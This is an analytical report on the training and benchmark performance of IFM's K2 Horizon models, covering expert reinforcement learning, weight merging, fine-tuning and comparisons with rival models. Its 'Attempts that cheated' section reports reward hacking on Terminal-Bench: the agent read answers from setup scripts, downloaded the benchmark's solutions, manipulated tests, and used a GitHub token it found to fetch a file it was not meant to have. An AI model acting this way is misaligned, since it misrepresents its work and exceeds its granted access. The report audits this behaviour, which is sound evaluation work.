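This figure includes tasks solved on a second try, after the first had failed. If a solver had a 50% chance on every task, rerunning its failures without any help would raise the share solved from 50% to 75%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so a plain rerun would probably have gained less, but it would have gained something. To isolate the advisor's effect, IFM would need to rerun the same failures without it, and the K2 Team reports no such test. Whether the gain came from the advisor or the retry matters less for collecting training data, since the aim is to get one good trajectory per task. The gain was largest on a set of terminal tasks, where the share solved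 rose from 30.5% to 66.9%.

### Five experts trained by reinforcement learning

IFM started each expert from the flagship's final mid-training checkpoint and trained it separately. Training one model on all domains together would have let it apply a skill from one domain in another, but fast progress in one domain can hold back progress in others. Separate training also let different teams work on different clusters. *Kimi K2* instead used a joint reinforcement-learning stage.

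| Expert | Training tasks | Scoring | Average score during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Questions that take several searches to answer | Language model compares the answer with a reference | 55.4% → 61.8% |
| Knowledge work | 5,600 office tasks | Language model inspects the finished files | 69.3% → 80.3% |
| Tool use | Personal-assistant and business-software tasks | Program checks the final database; language model checks the rest | 47.3% → 53.0% |
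| Reasoning | 7,500 hard problems, mainly in mathematics, science and coding | Fixed rules or a language model | Not given |
| Instruction following | 15,000 prompts, half of them on facts and when to admit not knowing | Fixed rules or a language model | Not given |

The algorithm is a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. The number of attempts, G, ranged from 8 for instruction following to 128 for tool use. If attempt i gets the score rᵢ, its advantage is

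Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

If one of four attempts scores 1 and the others score 0, the successful attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of about −0.58. If all the scores are equal, the standard deviation is zero and IFM discards the group.

Training then minimizes

L = −average over tasks of [ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|Tᵢ|) Σₜ ρᵢₜ · Aᵢ · log π(oᵢₜ) ].

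Here π(oᵢₜ) is the probability the model assigns to token t of attempt i, given everything before it. Minimizing L makes tokens from good attempts more likely and tokens from bad ones less likely. The inner sum covers only Tᵢ, the tokens the model wrote itself, and leaves out search results and other tool output. Dividing by the number of tokens in Tᵢ gives every attempt the same total weight, so each token in a failed attempt of 50,000 tokens counts a tenth as much as one in a failed attempt of 5,000.

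Some attempts take so long that the model has changed by the time they finish. The factor ρᵢₜ corrects for this. It is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that generated it, capped at 2. IFM dropped any attempt containing a token from a version more than five updates old.

The knowledge-work expert improved the most. IFM subtracted points for faulty tool calls, and the share of attempts containing one fell from 32.2% to 0.1%, mostly within 30 training steps. With the penalties included, the score rose from 58.9% to 80.2%, and about half the gain came from avoiding penalties. The expert also became more consistent. Its success rate on a single attempt rose from 73.3% to 89.3%, while the share of tasks it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 90.7% to 98.1%.

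The search expert's improvement is less certain. The expert's average score leaves out attempts that ran over the length limit, and the share of attempts cut off rose from 14.3% to 22.4%. If those attempts count as zero, the score rises only from 47.6% to 47.9%.

For the instruction-following expert, IFM chose rewards that would discourage guessing. On an answerable question, a correct answer scored 1, a wrong answer scored 0, and declining scored 0.25, so guessing had a higher expected reward than declining if the chance of being right was above 25%. On a question marked as one the model should decline, declining scored 1 and any answer scored 0.

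### Merging the experts

IFM combined the five experts by calculating new weights from theirs, which took a few minutes and no further training. IFM calls the method ISO-RAM because it joins two earlier methods.

ISO-merger, the method of Zhu, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *ISO*, splits a weight matrix into three parts:

W = U Σ Vᵀ.

V describes the input patterns the matrix responds to, Σ how strongly it responds to each (its singular values), and U the output each pattern produces. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning hardly changes Σ and that restoring the original Σ afterwards preserves most of what the model learned. The merge therefore keeps the original Σ₀ and combines only the experts' changes to U and V:

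U′ = polar(U₀ + c₁ΔU₁ + … + c₅ΔU₅)

V′ = polar(V₀ + c₁ΔV₁ + … + c₅ΔV₅)

W′ = U′ Σ₀ V′ᵀ.

The polar step finds the nearest matrix whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, as the formula for W requires. The coefficients c prevent double counting. If two experts made the same change, their coefficients should add up to about 1, but if their changes are unrelated, each can keep a coefficient of 1.

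IFM used ISO-merger for attention and the shared experts, which process every token, so all five specialists had changed them. It merged everything else with RAM, from Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*. That includes the routed experts inside the network, which hold about 98% of the flagship's parameters outside the embeddings. For each individual weight w, with A the set of specialists that changed it by more than 0.00001,

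w′ = w₀ + (sum of the changes made by the specialists in A) / |A|.

If no specialist changed the weight, it stays at w₀. If only the search expert changed it, by 0.001, the merged model keeps the full 0.001, while an ordinary average over five experts would reduce it to 0.0002. Yuan and colleagues merged three agents built on a 7B model, one of which had changed only 3.2% of the weights and another 54.3%. When they cut the changes unique to one agent to a third of their size, that agent's performance dropped sharply. Their method also enlarges such changes to compensate for losses elsewhere, but IFM left this step out.

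The K2 Team checked that keeping Σ₀ was safe for its own experts and found that it lost only 1.4% of an expert's change in the median matrix. The merge only requires this loss to be small, whatever the reason. The result is little evidence about reinforcement learning itself, because a small random change to a matrix with a longer side of 6,144, as all of these have, would lose about 1/√6,144 ≈ 1.3%. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning preserved the singular values little better than random changes would.

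### What each step added

Scores are in percent. The second column gives the score of the expert trained for each skill. The non-hallucination score is the share of questions the model declined to answer, out of those it did not answer correctly.

| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Expert | Merged | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web research) | 59.2 | 62.5 | 68.1 | 72.8 |
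| τ³-Banking | 11.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 | 34.0 |
| GDPval (office work) | 45.2 | 58.7 | 59.3 | Different scale |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 15.9 | 20.5 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 53.0 | 60.7 | 65.2 | Not given |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 23.5 | 23.8 | 24.5 | 23.0 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 15.1 | 20.8 | 34.9 | 74.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 37.8 | No expert | 46.1 | 70.2 |

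Merging kept about 65% of the expert's gain on τ³-Banking and 89% on Humanity's Last Exam. On the other measures that had an expert, the merged model outperformed it. The K2 Team suggests that skills transferred between domains. That is plausible, since an agent that follows instructions better may also search better, but the team reports no merges with one expert left out, which could show which skills helped.

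IFM then fine-tuned the merged model on 280B tokens of both correct and incorrect trajectories, followed by 50B tokens of only correct ones while lowering the learning rate. Five measures improved and have scores for every stage, and on all of them except BrowseComp, fine-tuning added more than reinforcement learning and merging combined. Results for the 32B and 36B-A4B models also suggest that fine-tuning contributed more. They went straight from mid-training to fine-tuning and reached 62.6% and 58.6% on Terminal-Bench, well above the much larger flagship's 46.1% before its fine-tuning. The K2 Team does not report fine-tuning the flagship without reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much the five experts contributed to the released model.

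Some of the fine-tuning gains may be specific to the tests. IFM used the prompt from AA-Omniscience to generate examples of declining to answer. If those examples were part of the fine-tuning data, the model was trained on the benchmark's wording, which could explain part of the jump in its non-hallucination score.

IFM ran Terminal-Bench with Terminus-2, a program that gives the agent a terminal that stays open, so a slow command can leave the screen unchanged for a while. At the end of mid-training, the model got stuck in 12.9% of attempts, trying to interrupt or kill a command for five or more turns in a row. After reinforcement learning and merging, it rarely repeated exactly the same commands, but it still got stuck in 11.6% of attempts. Fine-tuning reduced this to under 1%, because the model learned to wait.

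The difference comes from the training data. In the terminal data from the last stage of mid-training, the screen stayed unchanged before 446 of the agent's turns, and the agent never responded by waiting. In the Terminus-2 trajectories used for fine-tuning, it waited in 70.1% of such cases.

Fine-tuning also taught the model the reply format that Terminus-2 requires. The program rejected 1.49 replies per attempt before reinforcement learning, 3.26 from the merged model and 0.11 from the released one. Unlike waiting for a slow command, knowing this format does not help in every terminal, so developers who run the flagship in a different program may see a smaller improvement than the rise from 46.1% to 70.2%.

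## How well does the 375B model perform?

The 375B model is good at agent tasks for its size but weaker at expert-level science. It came first or second on eight of 12 agentic and coding benchmarks in IFM's comparison with four other open-weight models. But IFM left stronger open-weight models out of that comparison, and other developers have released much better ones since. In late October, Artificial Analysis gave the 375B model a score of 31 on its Intelligence Index, compared with 55 for Moonshot's new Kimi K3.1 Pro.

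### The benchmarks and the scores

The K2 Team tested the flagship on 17 benchmarks, most of them agent tasks. In Toolathlon-Verified, an agent has up to 100 steps to complete each of 108 tasks with tools from other software. In τ³-Banking, it handles requests from a bank's customers. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks in a computer terminal, such as recovering a damaged database. In SWE-Atlas-QnA, the agent answers questions about a software project by exploring its code. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has expert-level questions from many fields, and CritPt has research-level physics problems.

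GDPval-AA compares models' work on professional tasks and turns the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. Under the usual Elo formula, a model's expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((rival's rating − model's rating) / 400)).

The 375B model's rating of 1,441 means it should win about 42% of comparisons with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and 83% of comparisons with Nemotron 3 Ultra.

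All other scores in the table are in percent. A dash means that the K2 Team gives no score.

| | K2 Horizon 375B | GLM-5.2 | MiniMax M3 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Inkling | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 375B | 753B | 428B | 550B | 975B | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Active parameters | 23B | 40B | 23B | 55B | 41B | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| GDPval-AA (Elo) | 1,441 | 1,498 | 1,380 | 1,162 | 1,234 | 1,569 | 1,503 |
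| τ³-Banking | 34.0 | 34.6 | 15.3 | 14.2 | 29.1 | 31.1 | 28.7 |
| Toolathlon-Verified | 65.3 | 59.9 | 53.7 | 34.3 | 45.5 | 67.5 | 64.8 |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 25.3 | 26.2 | 20.5 | 8.0 | 12.8 | 33.5 | 28.0 |
| Apex-Agents (long professional tasks) | 24.8 | 26.9 | 23.8 | 9.0 | 19.0 | 28.6 | 25.4 |
| MCPMark (tools using a common standard, MCP) | 67.7 | 72.4 | 48.8 | 45.7 | 51.2 | 66.9 | 74.0 |
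| BrowseComp (web research) | 72.8 | – | 83.5 | 44.4 | 77.1 | 83.3 | – |
| WildClawBench (varied everyday tasks) | 50.9 | 55.0 | 56.4 | 34.2 | 52.3 | 50.4 | 60.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 70.2 | 77.9 | 65.2 | 53.9 | 55.1 | 80.9 | 75.7 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 42.7 | 50.5 | 45.4 | 39.9 | 46.1 | 52.5 | 50.1 |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA | 48.4 | 46.4 | 42.3 | – | 25.5 | – | – |
| SWE-bench Pro (changes to software projects) | 42.6 | 46.7 | 43.8 | 38.7 | 43.1 | 48.8 | – |
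| HLE | 32.0 | 41.1 | 39.0 | 28.4 | 31.9 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 87.3 | 89.5 | 92.9 | 86.7 | 87.2 | 91.1 | 89.6 |
| CritPt | 8.6 | 20.9 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 20.6 | 22.9 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 76.0 | 76.7 | 80.3 | 71.0 | 73.3 | 78.3 | 73.3 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 23.0 | 24.3 | 16.7 | 22.6 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 45.5 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 74.7 | 73.7 | 81.6 | 70.3 | 32.3 | 7.4 | 10.2 |

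The 375B model beats Nemotron 3 Ultra on all 17 measures where both have scores, with less than half the active parameters. Nemotron was its main rival among models with published training data, so K2 Horizon was probably the most capable model of that kind in September.

MiniMax M3 is the closest match in size to the 375B model. The 375B model leads it on ten of 18 measures, including most of the agent tasks, and trails it on HLE, GPQA Diamond and long texts. GLM-5.2, which is twice as large as the 375B model, leads it on 14 of 17 measures, though by only 0.6 points on τ³-Banking.

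The 375B model's coding results are mixed. It leads the open-weight models on SWE-Atlas-QnA and comes second on Terminal-Bench, but it is fourth of five on both SciCode and SWE-bench Pro. It is also less efficient than the best closed models. On Terminal-Bench it took 24.9 turns per attempt, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved more tasks (80.4% and 78.2%) in an average of 11.4 turns.

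The K2 Team names HLE and CritPt as the flagship's main weaknesses. The model scores nine points below GLM-5.2 on HLE. It ranks second among the five open-weight models on CritPt, but its score is less than half of GLM-5.2's.

On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, the flagship answers only 23.0% of the questions correctly but often declines to answer the others. Artificial Analysis combines the two measures by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, with no penalty for declining. For the flagship this gives

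23.0 − (100 − 23.0) × (1 − 0.747) ≈ 3.5.

The same calculation gives about 4 for GLM-5.2, −3 for Terra and −10 for Luna. The K2 Team attributes the flagship's result to "strong factual grounding", but its caution about answering is a better explanation, because both GPT-5.6 models answer nearly twice as many questions correctly. IFM also used this benchmark's prompt to generate examples of declining to answer, which may have helped.

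The 375B flagship beats GPT-5.6 Luna on four of 17 measures and GPT-5.6 Terra on four of 15, including τ³-Banking in both cases. The K2 Team writes that the model "approaches closed frontier models on agentic tasks", but Luna was not OpenAI's best model. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Luna at 51, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59 and Claude Fable 5 at 60.

### Choices that affect the comparison

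An agent's score depends partly on its harness, the program that gives the model its tools and manages its context. For the benchmarks in Artificial Analysis's index, IFM followed that organization's setup and, according to its September model card, took the rivals' scores from Artificial Analysis where it could. For the other benchmarks, IFM generally ran the rivals in its own harness. On BrowseComp, however, each rival used the harness its developer had described, so the scores compare whole systems more than models. The flagship used a method from DeepSeek that clears the earlier search history when it reaches 95,000 tokens.

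The K2 Team reports success on single attempts, sometimes averaged over several runs, and so avoids one of the problems with K2 Think's disputed scores. But some of the differences are too small to mean much. The flagship's lead over Luna on MCPMark is 0.8 points, or one task out of 129, and the K2 Team ran the test only once. If the tasks are a random sample, the standard error of the flagship's score is

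√(0.677 × 0.323 / 129) ≈ 4.1 percentage points.

Its half-point lead over Terra on Toolathlon-Verified is also within the noise. Its 5.4-point lead over GLM-5.2 on that benchmark is more likely to be real, because it equals about six tasks and is averaged over three runs.

Two other choices may favor the flagship. The K2 Team tested Terra at "high" reasoning effort, but Luna and GLM-5.2 at "max". It also kept only the text tasks from Apex-Agents and WildClawBench, which left just 29 tasks in WildClawBench. That makes sense for a model that cannot process images, but the scores don't measure performance on work that involves them.

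IFM cut off the agents' internet access on SWE-Atlas-QnA and SWE-bench Pro. This stops an agent from looking up a published fix, but it also makes the scores hard to compare with those from ordinary runs.

The choice of comparison models matters more than any of this. The K2 Team writes that at release the flagship was the strongest or second-strongest open-weight model on most agentic and coding benchmarks, but this is true only among the five models in its table. The team's own results for the mid-size models include Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which beats the flagship on six of the nine measures they share. On τ³-Banking and Terminal-Bench, Qwen scores higher than every open-weight model in the table above. Qwen is dense, so it uses slightly more parameters per token than the flagship, but it has less than a tenth as many in total.

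The table also omits Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July and IFM used as a teacher model. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated it 1,668 on GDPval-AA. If the table included Qwen and Kimi K3, the flagship would fall from second to third or lower on GDPval-AA, τ³-Banking and Terminal-Bench.

### What Artificial Analysis measured

On launch day, Artificial Analysis gave the 375B model 47 points on its Intelligence Index, 30 more than its predecessor (presumably K2 Think V2). 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026) reproduces Artificial Analysis's post.

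Part of that jump reflects a change in IFM's goals. Artificial Analysis (2026) had shifted the index toward agent tasks in June, and IFM had not tuned K2 Think V2 for them.

Open-weight models with higher scores were also available when the flagship came out. In August, Willison (2026) reported 53 points for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 52 for Luna and Qwen3.8-27B.

The index also provides a rough check on IFM's own figures. The K2 Team's table has nine percentages from the benchmarks in the index, with a simple average of 49.8 for the flagship and 54.4 for GLM-5.2. That is a gap of 4.6 points, while Artificial Analysis found a gap of six. The gaps should not match exactly, because the index uses different weights and includes GDPval-AA. They are close enough to suggest that IFM did not greatly inflate its scores.

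In late October, Artificial Analysis listed the flagship at 31 points. The index had changed, but the model had not become worse, since the K2 Team's November scores are the same as those IFM published in September. Raschka (2026) points out in *AA Intelligence Index* that scores from different versions of the index may differ because the tests are different.

The flagship used 130 million output tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis index, slightly below the median of 140 million for large open-weight models. Artificial Analysis listed the model's cost as $0.00 per task because the one provider it tracked was charging nothing at the time. In July, using an earlier version of the index, it estimated the cost per task at $0.21 for Luna, $0.32 for GLM-5.2 and $0.94 for Kimi K3.

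No other organization appears to have published a broad independent test of the flagship.

### Attempts that cheated

Reward hacking, in which an agent exploits loopholes in a task, can happen in benchmarks as well as in training. The K2 Team checked for it on Terminal-Bench, where the flagship had passed 500 of its 712 attempts, eight at each of 89 tasks.

The team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at medium reasoning effort, to judge whether the agent in each successful attempt had solved the task through its own reasoning. They gave the judge the task, a record of everything the agent had done, a reference solution and the output of the grading program.

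The judge flagged 24 of the 500 passes (4.8%), on ten of the tasks:

| What the agent did | Passes |
|---|---|
| Read the expected answer in the task's setup or generator scripts | 8 |
| Copied a fix from the original project's public repository | 5 |
| Used correct results visible in the files provided, such as the project's history | 5 |
| Downloaded the benchmark's own solution and tests | 4 |
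| Manipulated the tests | 2 |

All five copied fixes were for the same task, so the agent took this shortcut in most of its eight attempts at it.

In one attempt, the agent had to recover data from a database's encrypted log, but opening the database deleted the log. After concluding that recovery was impossible, the agent noticed a GitHub access token in the environment and searched for the task online. It found the benchmark's public repository, wrote "Jackpot!", downloaded another copy of the log and decrypted it. It recovered the data, but only by using a file it was not supposed to have. The word "jackpot" appears in four of the 500 successful attempts, and the judge flagged all four.

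Counting the flagged passes as failures lowers the flagship's score from 70.2% to 66.9%. Its lead over MiniMax M3, which has an uncorrected score of 65.2%, shrinks from 5.0 points to 1.7. The flagship would keep second place in the table even if none of MiniMax M3's passes came from cheating. The K2 Team did not audit the rivals' attempts, so the corrected score is not directly comparable with theirs.

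Cutting off internet access would have prevented nine cases, the copied fixes and the downloaded solutions. The other 15 apparently relied on files already in the environment. Blocking the internet, as IFM did for SWE-Atlas-QnA and SWE-bench Pro, therefore may not have prevented all cheating on those benchmarks, and IFM reports no similar audit of them. The judge may also have missed some cheating or flagged legitimate work, and the K2 Team does not say how often people agreed with it.

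### Finding mistakes in mathematics papers

The K2 Team also built a benchmark, MathErrataBench, because it had few research-level mathematics tasks with answers a program could check. A model reads the source text of a preprint (a paper posted online, often before peer review) and lists the mistakes it finds. It must give each mistake's location, type and severity, and explain what is wrong.

The benchmark has 200 preprints, mainly in numerical analysis, the study of methods for approximate calculation. The team identified most of the 717 known mistakes from corrections that the papers' authors made in later versions, which makes them more realistic than errors inserted for a test. One paper simulated a quantity that can never be negative with a random process that is negative half the time. Another paper claimed in a theorem that an error shrinks with the fourth power of the step size,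 but expanding the formula gives only the third power.

The team did not count typos as mistakes. It rated a mistake as minor if a short, routine repair would fix it, and as serious if the result needed an essentially new proof, lost much of its content or could not be repaired. It rated only 47 mistakes as serious.

GPT-5.6 Luna judged which known mistakes each model found. A paper is "complete" in the table if the model found every known mistake in it.

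| Model | Weights | All mistakes found | Serious mistakes found | Complete papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 77.4% | 95.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 54.1% | 83.0% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 53.8% | 80.9% | 24.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 51.9% | 78.7% | 16.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 51.5% | 89.4% | 17.0% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 48.8% | 68.1% | 17.0% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro-RL | Open | 36.8% | 63.8% | 14.0% |
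| K2 Horizon 375B | Open | 35.7% | 55.3% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Open | 33.5% | 57.4% | 9.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Open | 30.7% | 57.4% | 8.5% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | Closed | 21.6% | 53.2% | 6.0% |

The flagship ranks eighth of the 11 models. The K2 Team notes that the model had no training for this task and still came within about a point of MiMo, which has 1.02T parameters. The flagship also found more mistakes overall than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, but one fewer serious mistake than either (26 compared with 27).

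Models are not penalized for reporting mistakes that are not on the list. The K2 Team chose this rule because the list is incomplete, so an unlisted report may well be correct. But the rule favors models that report many mistakes. GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 per paper, while the others reported two to seven. The papers average 3.6 known mistakes each, of which Astra found about 2.8. Its other dozen or so reports per paper could be real mistakes or false alarms, and a referee would have to check them all.

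GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini-3.8-Flash also ran at medium reasoning effort, while the others ran at their maximum. GLM-5.3's small gap to Sol and Fable might therefore be larger if all the models ran at the same effort. Some models may also have trained on the corrected versions, which are public.

Overstatements in a paper's ordinary text, such as a claim of faster convergence than the analysis proves, were especially hard to find. The average model found 35% of these, compared with 53% of broken proof steps. This may be because checking such a claim means comparing it with results elsewhere in the paper, whereas a faulty proof step can often be checked on its own.

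Models also often misdescribed the mistakes they found. Depending on the model, only 41–56% of these descriptions had the right severity, type and, where relevant, theorem label. GPT-6 Astra found and correctly described every known mistake in just 12% of the papers, and the flagship did so in 5%. Between them, the 11 models missed 72 mistakes, only one of which was serious.

### Standing in December 2026

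Artificial Analysis's scores from late October give the fairest recent comparison. The flagship's score dates from 25 October, and *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported the other models' scores on 23 October. According to Raschka's records, Artificial Analysis was using version 4.3.2 of its index on 24 October, so the scores probably all come from that version.

| Model | Weights | Intelligence Index, late October 2026 |
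|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 58 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open since 4 November | 55 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 53 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 53 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | 53 |
| K2 Horizon 375B | Open | 31 |
| Median large open-weight model | Open | 18 |

The flagship is well above the median for open-weight models with more than 150B parameters, but far below the leaders, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy4. Size explains only part of the gap. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), but Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較* places an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash just behind the two leaders. The K2 Team lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 552B parameters with 16B active, so it uses less computation per token than K2 Horizon.

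Artificial Analysis has since replaced or revised all nine tests that were in the index at K2 Horizon's launch, so neither of the flagship's scores is comparable with scores on the current version, 5.0.1.

The gap has probably grown since October. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared the leading models on 3 December using a separate Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, while Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323. Raschka did not include K2 Horizon, but Claude Fable 5 had reached Ergo's score by June. In July, Fable 5 scored 60 on the Intelligence Index, and in September K2 Horizon scored 47 on nearly the same version. Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December, is therefore very likely well ahead of K2 Horizon.

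## How good are the three small models?

In IFM's comparison with rivals of similar size, the 7B and 3.7B models clearly lead on agent tasks and do very well in competition mathematics. They score lower than Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models on knowledge and graduate-level science. The 0.9B model leads in programming and mathematics, but its results give little support to MBZUAI's claim that it is also the best of its size at reasoning and tool use.

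### Which models are the same size?

The models' names are a poor guide to their relative sizes, because IFM's exclude embeddings and Alibaba's seem to include them. Without embeddings, the K2 Team counts 6.9B parameters in IFM's 7B model and 7.4B in Qwen3.5-9B, and 3.8B in IFM's 3.7B model and 3.9B in Qwen3.5-4B, so both pairs are closely matched. IFM has a clear size advantage in the smallest pair, with 0.88B parameters in its 0.9B model compared with 0.60B in Qwen3.5-0.8B.

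### Results for the 7B and 3.7B models

The scores below are percentages, and a dash means the K2 Team reported no score. The team also compared the 3.7B model with G9v3 3B and Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, neither of which came first on any benchmark.

| Benchmark | K2 Horizon 7B | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.2 8B | Gemma 4 12B | K2 Horizon 3.7B | Qwen3.5-4B | Granite 4.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
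| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software projects) | 72.4 | 50.8 | 47.7 | 30.6 | 65.6 | 41.2 | 32.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 44.6 | 29.2 | 18.4 | 27.3 | 39.7 | 25.8 | 13.9 |
| τ³-Banking | 25.8 | 7.0 | 7.6 | – | 17.7 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| BFCL v4 (calling tools correctly) | 67.0 | 65.7 | 48.4 | 60.5 | 64.6 | 55.7 | 50.8 |
| SciCode | 33.6 | 27.5 | 30.4 | 38.2 | 25.8 | 16.1 | 24.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 72.7 | 65.6 | 73.2 | 72.0 | 64.5 | 55.8 | 69.7 |
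| Humanity's Last Exam | 19.5 | 14.9 | 9.7 | 15.7 | 14.0 | 9.9 | 6.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.6 | 80.6 | 63.1 | 75.3 | 68.9 | 77.1 | 55.9 |
| AA-LCR (long texts) | 68.0 | 65.3 | 43.3 | 61.7 | 58.0 | 61.0 | 24.3 |
| AIME 2026 | 90.2 | 88.0 | 90.6 | 79.6 | 90.8 | 85.7 | 80.2 |
| HMMT February 2026 | 77.8 | 65.7 | 66.5 | 63.1 | 75.2 | 61.6 | 57.2 |

MBZUAI called the 7B the best model under 10B parameters. The 7B leads on eight of the 11 tests, excluding Gemma 4 12B, which is too large for that class. It effectively ties with Granite on two more, since the 0.4-point gap on AIME is about a tenth of one question. It clearly loses only on GPQA Diamond, where it trails Qwen3.5-9B by five points.

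The 3.7B model leads on eight of 11 tests, but MBZUAI's claim was specifically about its reasoning. The claim holds for competition mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam, but not for GPQA Diamond, where Qwen3.5-4B is eight points ahead, or for reasoning over long texts.

On SWE-bench Verified, the 7B solved 362 of the 500 tasks, compared with 254 for Qwen3.5-9B, a gap much too large to be chance. The 3.7B also beat every larger rival in the table. IFM cut off the agents' internet access, as it did on SWE-bench Pro, and set no limit on the number of steps. The K2 Team does not say whether the rivals' scores come from the same setup.

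The training data probably explains much of the lead. Each SWE-bench task requires a fix to a real software project, and IFM trained its models on millions of coding tasks and documents based on pull requests. The advantage is smaller in other kinds of programming. Granite beats both models on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, and Gemma beats the 7B on SciCode.

The mathematics scores also depend on very long answers. The K2 Team allowed up to 500,000 tokens per answer on AIME and 256,000 on HMMT. On the 7B's model card, IFM recommends allowing at least 32,768 tokens, but a user who sets the limit at that minimum may get lower scores.

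### Where Qwen3.5 is ahead

The K2 Team ran the knowledge tests MMLU and MMLU-Pro on the small models at the end of mid-training, before any post-training. Its final results for these models do not include either test.

| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Horizon 7B, after mid-training | 83.3 | 75.7 | 89.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, base / finished | 87.4 / 88.1 | 80.7 / 82.3 | 80.4 / 89.9 |
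| K2 Horizon 3.7B, after mid-training | 80.7 | 73.0 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, base / finished | 84.3 / 85.2 | 77.2 / 79.4 | 78.5 / 89.7 |
| K2 Horizon 0.9B, after mid-training | 44.4 | 40.3 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, base / finished | 52.9 / 53.2 | 36.5 / 42.3 | 38.9 / 61.0 |

On MMLU, all three IFM models also trail Alibaba's base Qwen models, which are a fairer comparison than the finished ones because they have had no post-training either. Post-training raised the Qwen models' MMLU scores by less than a point, so it probably did not close IFM's gap of four to nine points. The gap in instruction following is less certain, because IFM later trained the 0.9B model on that skill and has not reported a new IFEval score.

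The K2 Team describes how it tested the 7B and 3.7B on IFBench (following instructions) and AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge), but its results tables for these models don't include results from either test. Those scores would help settle whether the two models are the best of their size in general or mainly the best agents.

### Post-training the 7B and 3.7B

These two models went through much the same steps as the flagship, with somewhat shorter fine-tuning (250B tokens instead of 330B).

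Unlike the flagship, both also had a coding expert. IFM began training this expert from a checkpoint that had already been through reinforcement learning in mathematics. The K2 Team reports that this worked better than starting from the mid-trained model, but gives no figures. One plausible reason is that a model learns nothing from a task it always fails, and practice in careful reasoning may have helped the expert solve some of the coding tasks from the start.

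Post-training did not improve every score. The 3.7B model's score on GPQA Diamond fell from 73.3% after mid-training to 68.9% after post-training. The K2 Team averaged the first score over 16 attempts per question and the second over five, and may have worded the prompt differently, so the real decline could be smaller.

The last step, a short stage of Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), was new. IFM used it to correct the small models' tendency to repeat themselves endlessly, which long training on agent tasks had caused.

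### How FTPO stops endless repetition

A reasoning model sometimes writes a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the sign again" and repeats it until it runs out of tokens. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes these loops to three causes that reinforce each other. A stuck model falls back on words it overuses, such as "Wait" or "So". Each repetition makes the next one more likely. At a low temperature setting, the model nearly always chooses its most likely token, so it is unlikely to leave the loop by chance.

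*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) introduced FTPO to remove clichés from fiction. If a model kept naming princesses Elara, FTPO trained it at the point where it was about to write "Elara", raising the scores of several other names. Liquid AI applied the same idea to the start of a loop.

The K2 Team says only that it used examples from the models' own loops. *Jais 3* (2026), IFM's report on six Arabic models built from K2 Horizon, describes the procedure in detail:

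1. The model answers many prompts at low temperature, which makes loops more common.
2. A program looks for any passage of text that occurs at least four times in a row and covers at least 60 characters.
3. The program marks the first token of the first repetition as "rejected". In the example above, this is the second "Wait".
4. It marks up to 20 other tokens that the model had considered plausible at that point as "chosen".
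5. Training raises the chosen tokens above the rejected one, and changes little else.

Before a model calculates probabilities, it gives every token a score, z. For a chosen token c and the rejected token r, let Δ = z_c − z_r. The training minimizes the average over the chosen tokens of

w · log(1 + exp(2 − Δ)), where w = (2 − Δ)/2, kept between 0 and 1.

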